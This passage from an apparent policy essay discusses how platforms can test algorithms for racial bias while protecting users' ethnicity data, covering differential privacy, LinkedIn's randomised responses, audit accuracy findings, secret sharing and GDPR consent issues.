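A company can still benefit from a survey without seeing the individual answers. It gets favourable publicity when it announces the test, and may face no consequences if it never publishes the results or loses interest in the subject. Axios (2025) reported that the head of Meta's civil rights team left in January 2025, in the same week that the company made a series of politically conservative changes. This shows how much voluntary projects depend on a company's current priorities, though it doesn't prove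 that the survey was insincere.

External obligations are more reliable. Meta uses estimates of race to measure whether its system distributes certain advertisements fairly, and the consulting firm Guidehouse verifies that it complies with the agreed measures. A platform that asks for ethnicity data could commit in advance to a publication date and an outside check. If it failed to publish, users would at least know that it had broken its promise.

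### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from a published result. An algorithm meets the standard if, for every possible result,

P(result with Anna's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Anna's data),

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including Anna can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna is among the minority users in a published count. After seeing the count, they can be at most 62% sure. At ε = 0.05, the maximum is 51%.

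A common method adds random noise to each count, with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. If an algorithm favours 40 of 400 minority volunteers, the true rate is 10%. At ε = 0.5, the noise is typically about 3 people either way, so the published rate would usually be between 9% and 11%. At ε = 0.05, the noise is typically about 28 people, and the published rate could easily be 3% or 17%.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the group, so it distorts the results for small groups most. If only 50 minority users volunteer and the algorithm favours 5 of them, noise of up to 3 people either way can shift the measured rate from 10% to anywhere between 4% and 16%. Such a small sample also has ordinary random error.

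The protection also weakens as more results about the same people are released. Ten results, each at ε = 0.5, can have a combined ε of 5. A platform that repeats its test every month has to divide its privacy budget among the tests, which makes each one less accurate.

LinkedIn adds the randomness earlier, to members' answers themselves. With six racial and ethnic categories, its system keeps each true answer with probability

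e^ε / (e^ε + 5),

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five. LinkedIn uses ε = 4.5, so it changes only about 5% of answers. On its own, this is weak protection. If someone thought two categories equally likely for a member, seeing the randomised answer could make them almost 99% sure. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that 4.5 is high, but rely on encryption, rapid deletion and minimum group sizes as well.

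The company has used the whole system to test two of its ranking algorithms. It found no significant disadvantage for historically marginalised groups in the top six positions of one, and no significant difference in quality between six racial and ethnic groups in the other. The tests excluded residents of some American states because of local privacy laws. Strong technical protection therefore doesn't prevent a large platform from running bias tests, although these tests relied mostly on estimates of race.

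### How much noise a test can tolerate

He and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that comparisons between groups are reliable at an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, while a stricter setting of 0.05 requires more than 5,000. The figures come from *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), which simulated audits with two American datasets. One model predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted whether people on low incomes in New York had public health insurance. The researchers added noise to tables of each model's right and wrong predictions for two racial groups, then compared the resulting gaps between the groups with those in the full data.

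Zaccour and colleagues use "reliable" to mean that the noise is very unlikely to mislead an auditor about whether a gap exists or which group it affects. The estimated size of the gap can still be considerably wrong. They created versions of the data with very large gaps. In these, with 1,000 people and ε = 0.5, only 8% of estimates for the insurance model and 41% for the parole model fell within the range that the full data supported.

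Much of this error came from the small sample. Halving the noise by raising ε to 1 improved the figures only to 20% and 52%. With the full samples of 66,525 and 7,750 people, every estimate at ε = 0.5 fell within the range.

The large gaps were also extreme and hard to miss, because the researchers had reassigned 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. Smaller gaps are much easier to misread, even without added noise. When the real gap was 7 percentage points, the other group appeared to be at a disadvantage in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people.

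The rule of thumb is therefore too optimistic for many platforms that rely on volunteers. A thousand answers may include only 50 from minority users, and Zaccour and colleagues themselves warn against very low values of ε when groups are small or unequal in size. Such a platform would do better to use multi-party computation and a minimum group size, and add noise only to the figures it publishes.

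In the same study, synthetic data from four programs performed much worse. Whenever the real data contained a gap between groups, the synthetic data understated it, and the data from one program always suggested that the groups were equal. A platform that relies on Article 4a could use this finding to help explain why synthetic data are not enough.

### How safeguards affect consent

Users who agree to a well-protected test accept a smaller risk than users whose answers go into an ordinary database. The platform has to describe that risk accurately for consent to be informed, which is difficult because few people know what a secret share is. He et al. cite research by Kacsmar et al., who found that people struggled with abstract definitions of such techniques but understood concrete examples. The purpose of the data sharing still mattered most to them. A platform could write: "We will split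 your answer into two random numbers. We will keep one and a university will keep the other. Nobody can read your answer without both."

Technology can also hide who refused to give their ethnicity. In the protocol in *Co-designing for Compliance*, the independent body asks candidates for their ethnicity, splits the code for each answer into shares, and sends the employer one share per candidate. If someone declines, it splits the code −1 instead, and the joint calculation later leaves that person out. The shares look equally random either way, so the employer can't tell who refused and can't punish them for it. Meta's survey lacked this protection because Meta knew who had responded.

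Hiding refusals removes one of the main reasons to fear saying no, but only for applicants who believe their refusal will stay hidden. Applicants who distrust the employer may also distrust its explanation of the mathematics. The employer can still pressure applicants in other ways, for example by announcing that it expects everyone to take part. Consent given under that pressure is not free, however well the system protects the answer. The protocol therefore needs other measures to reduce pressure, such as asking only after the hiring decision.

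Secret-shared answers may also remain personal data. Each share carries a pseudonymous number, which someone must be able to link to a person's outcomes for the test to work. The GDPR generally treats pseudonymised data as personal data if someone could identify the person with additional information, taking into account the means reasonably likely to be used. A platform could argue that it can't learn anyone's ethnicity from a random share because it has no lawful or practical way to get the other share. That argument is plausible but uncertain. In designs like Meta's, the organisation that reads the answers before splitting them can't rely on it, because that organisation clearly processes special-category data.

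A platform that relies on consent must be able to find a user's shares, because users can withdraw consent at any time. If it destroyed the link between people and shares to make the data anonymous, it could no longer delete one person's answer. The safest arrangement is for users to withdraw through the independent body, which could replace their shares with new ones that encode a refusal. The platform would not learn who had withdrawn, provided that the body replaced some other users' shares at the same time.
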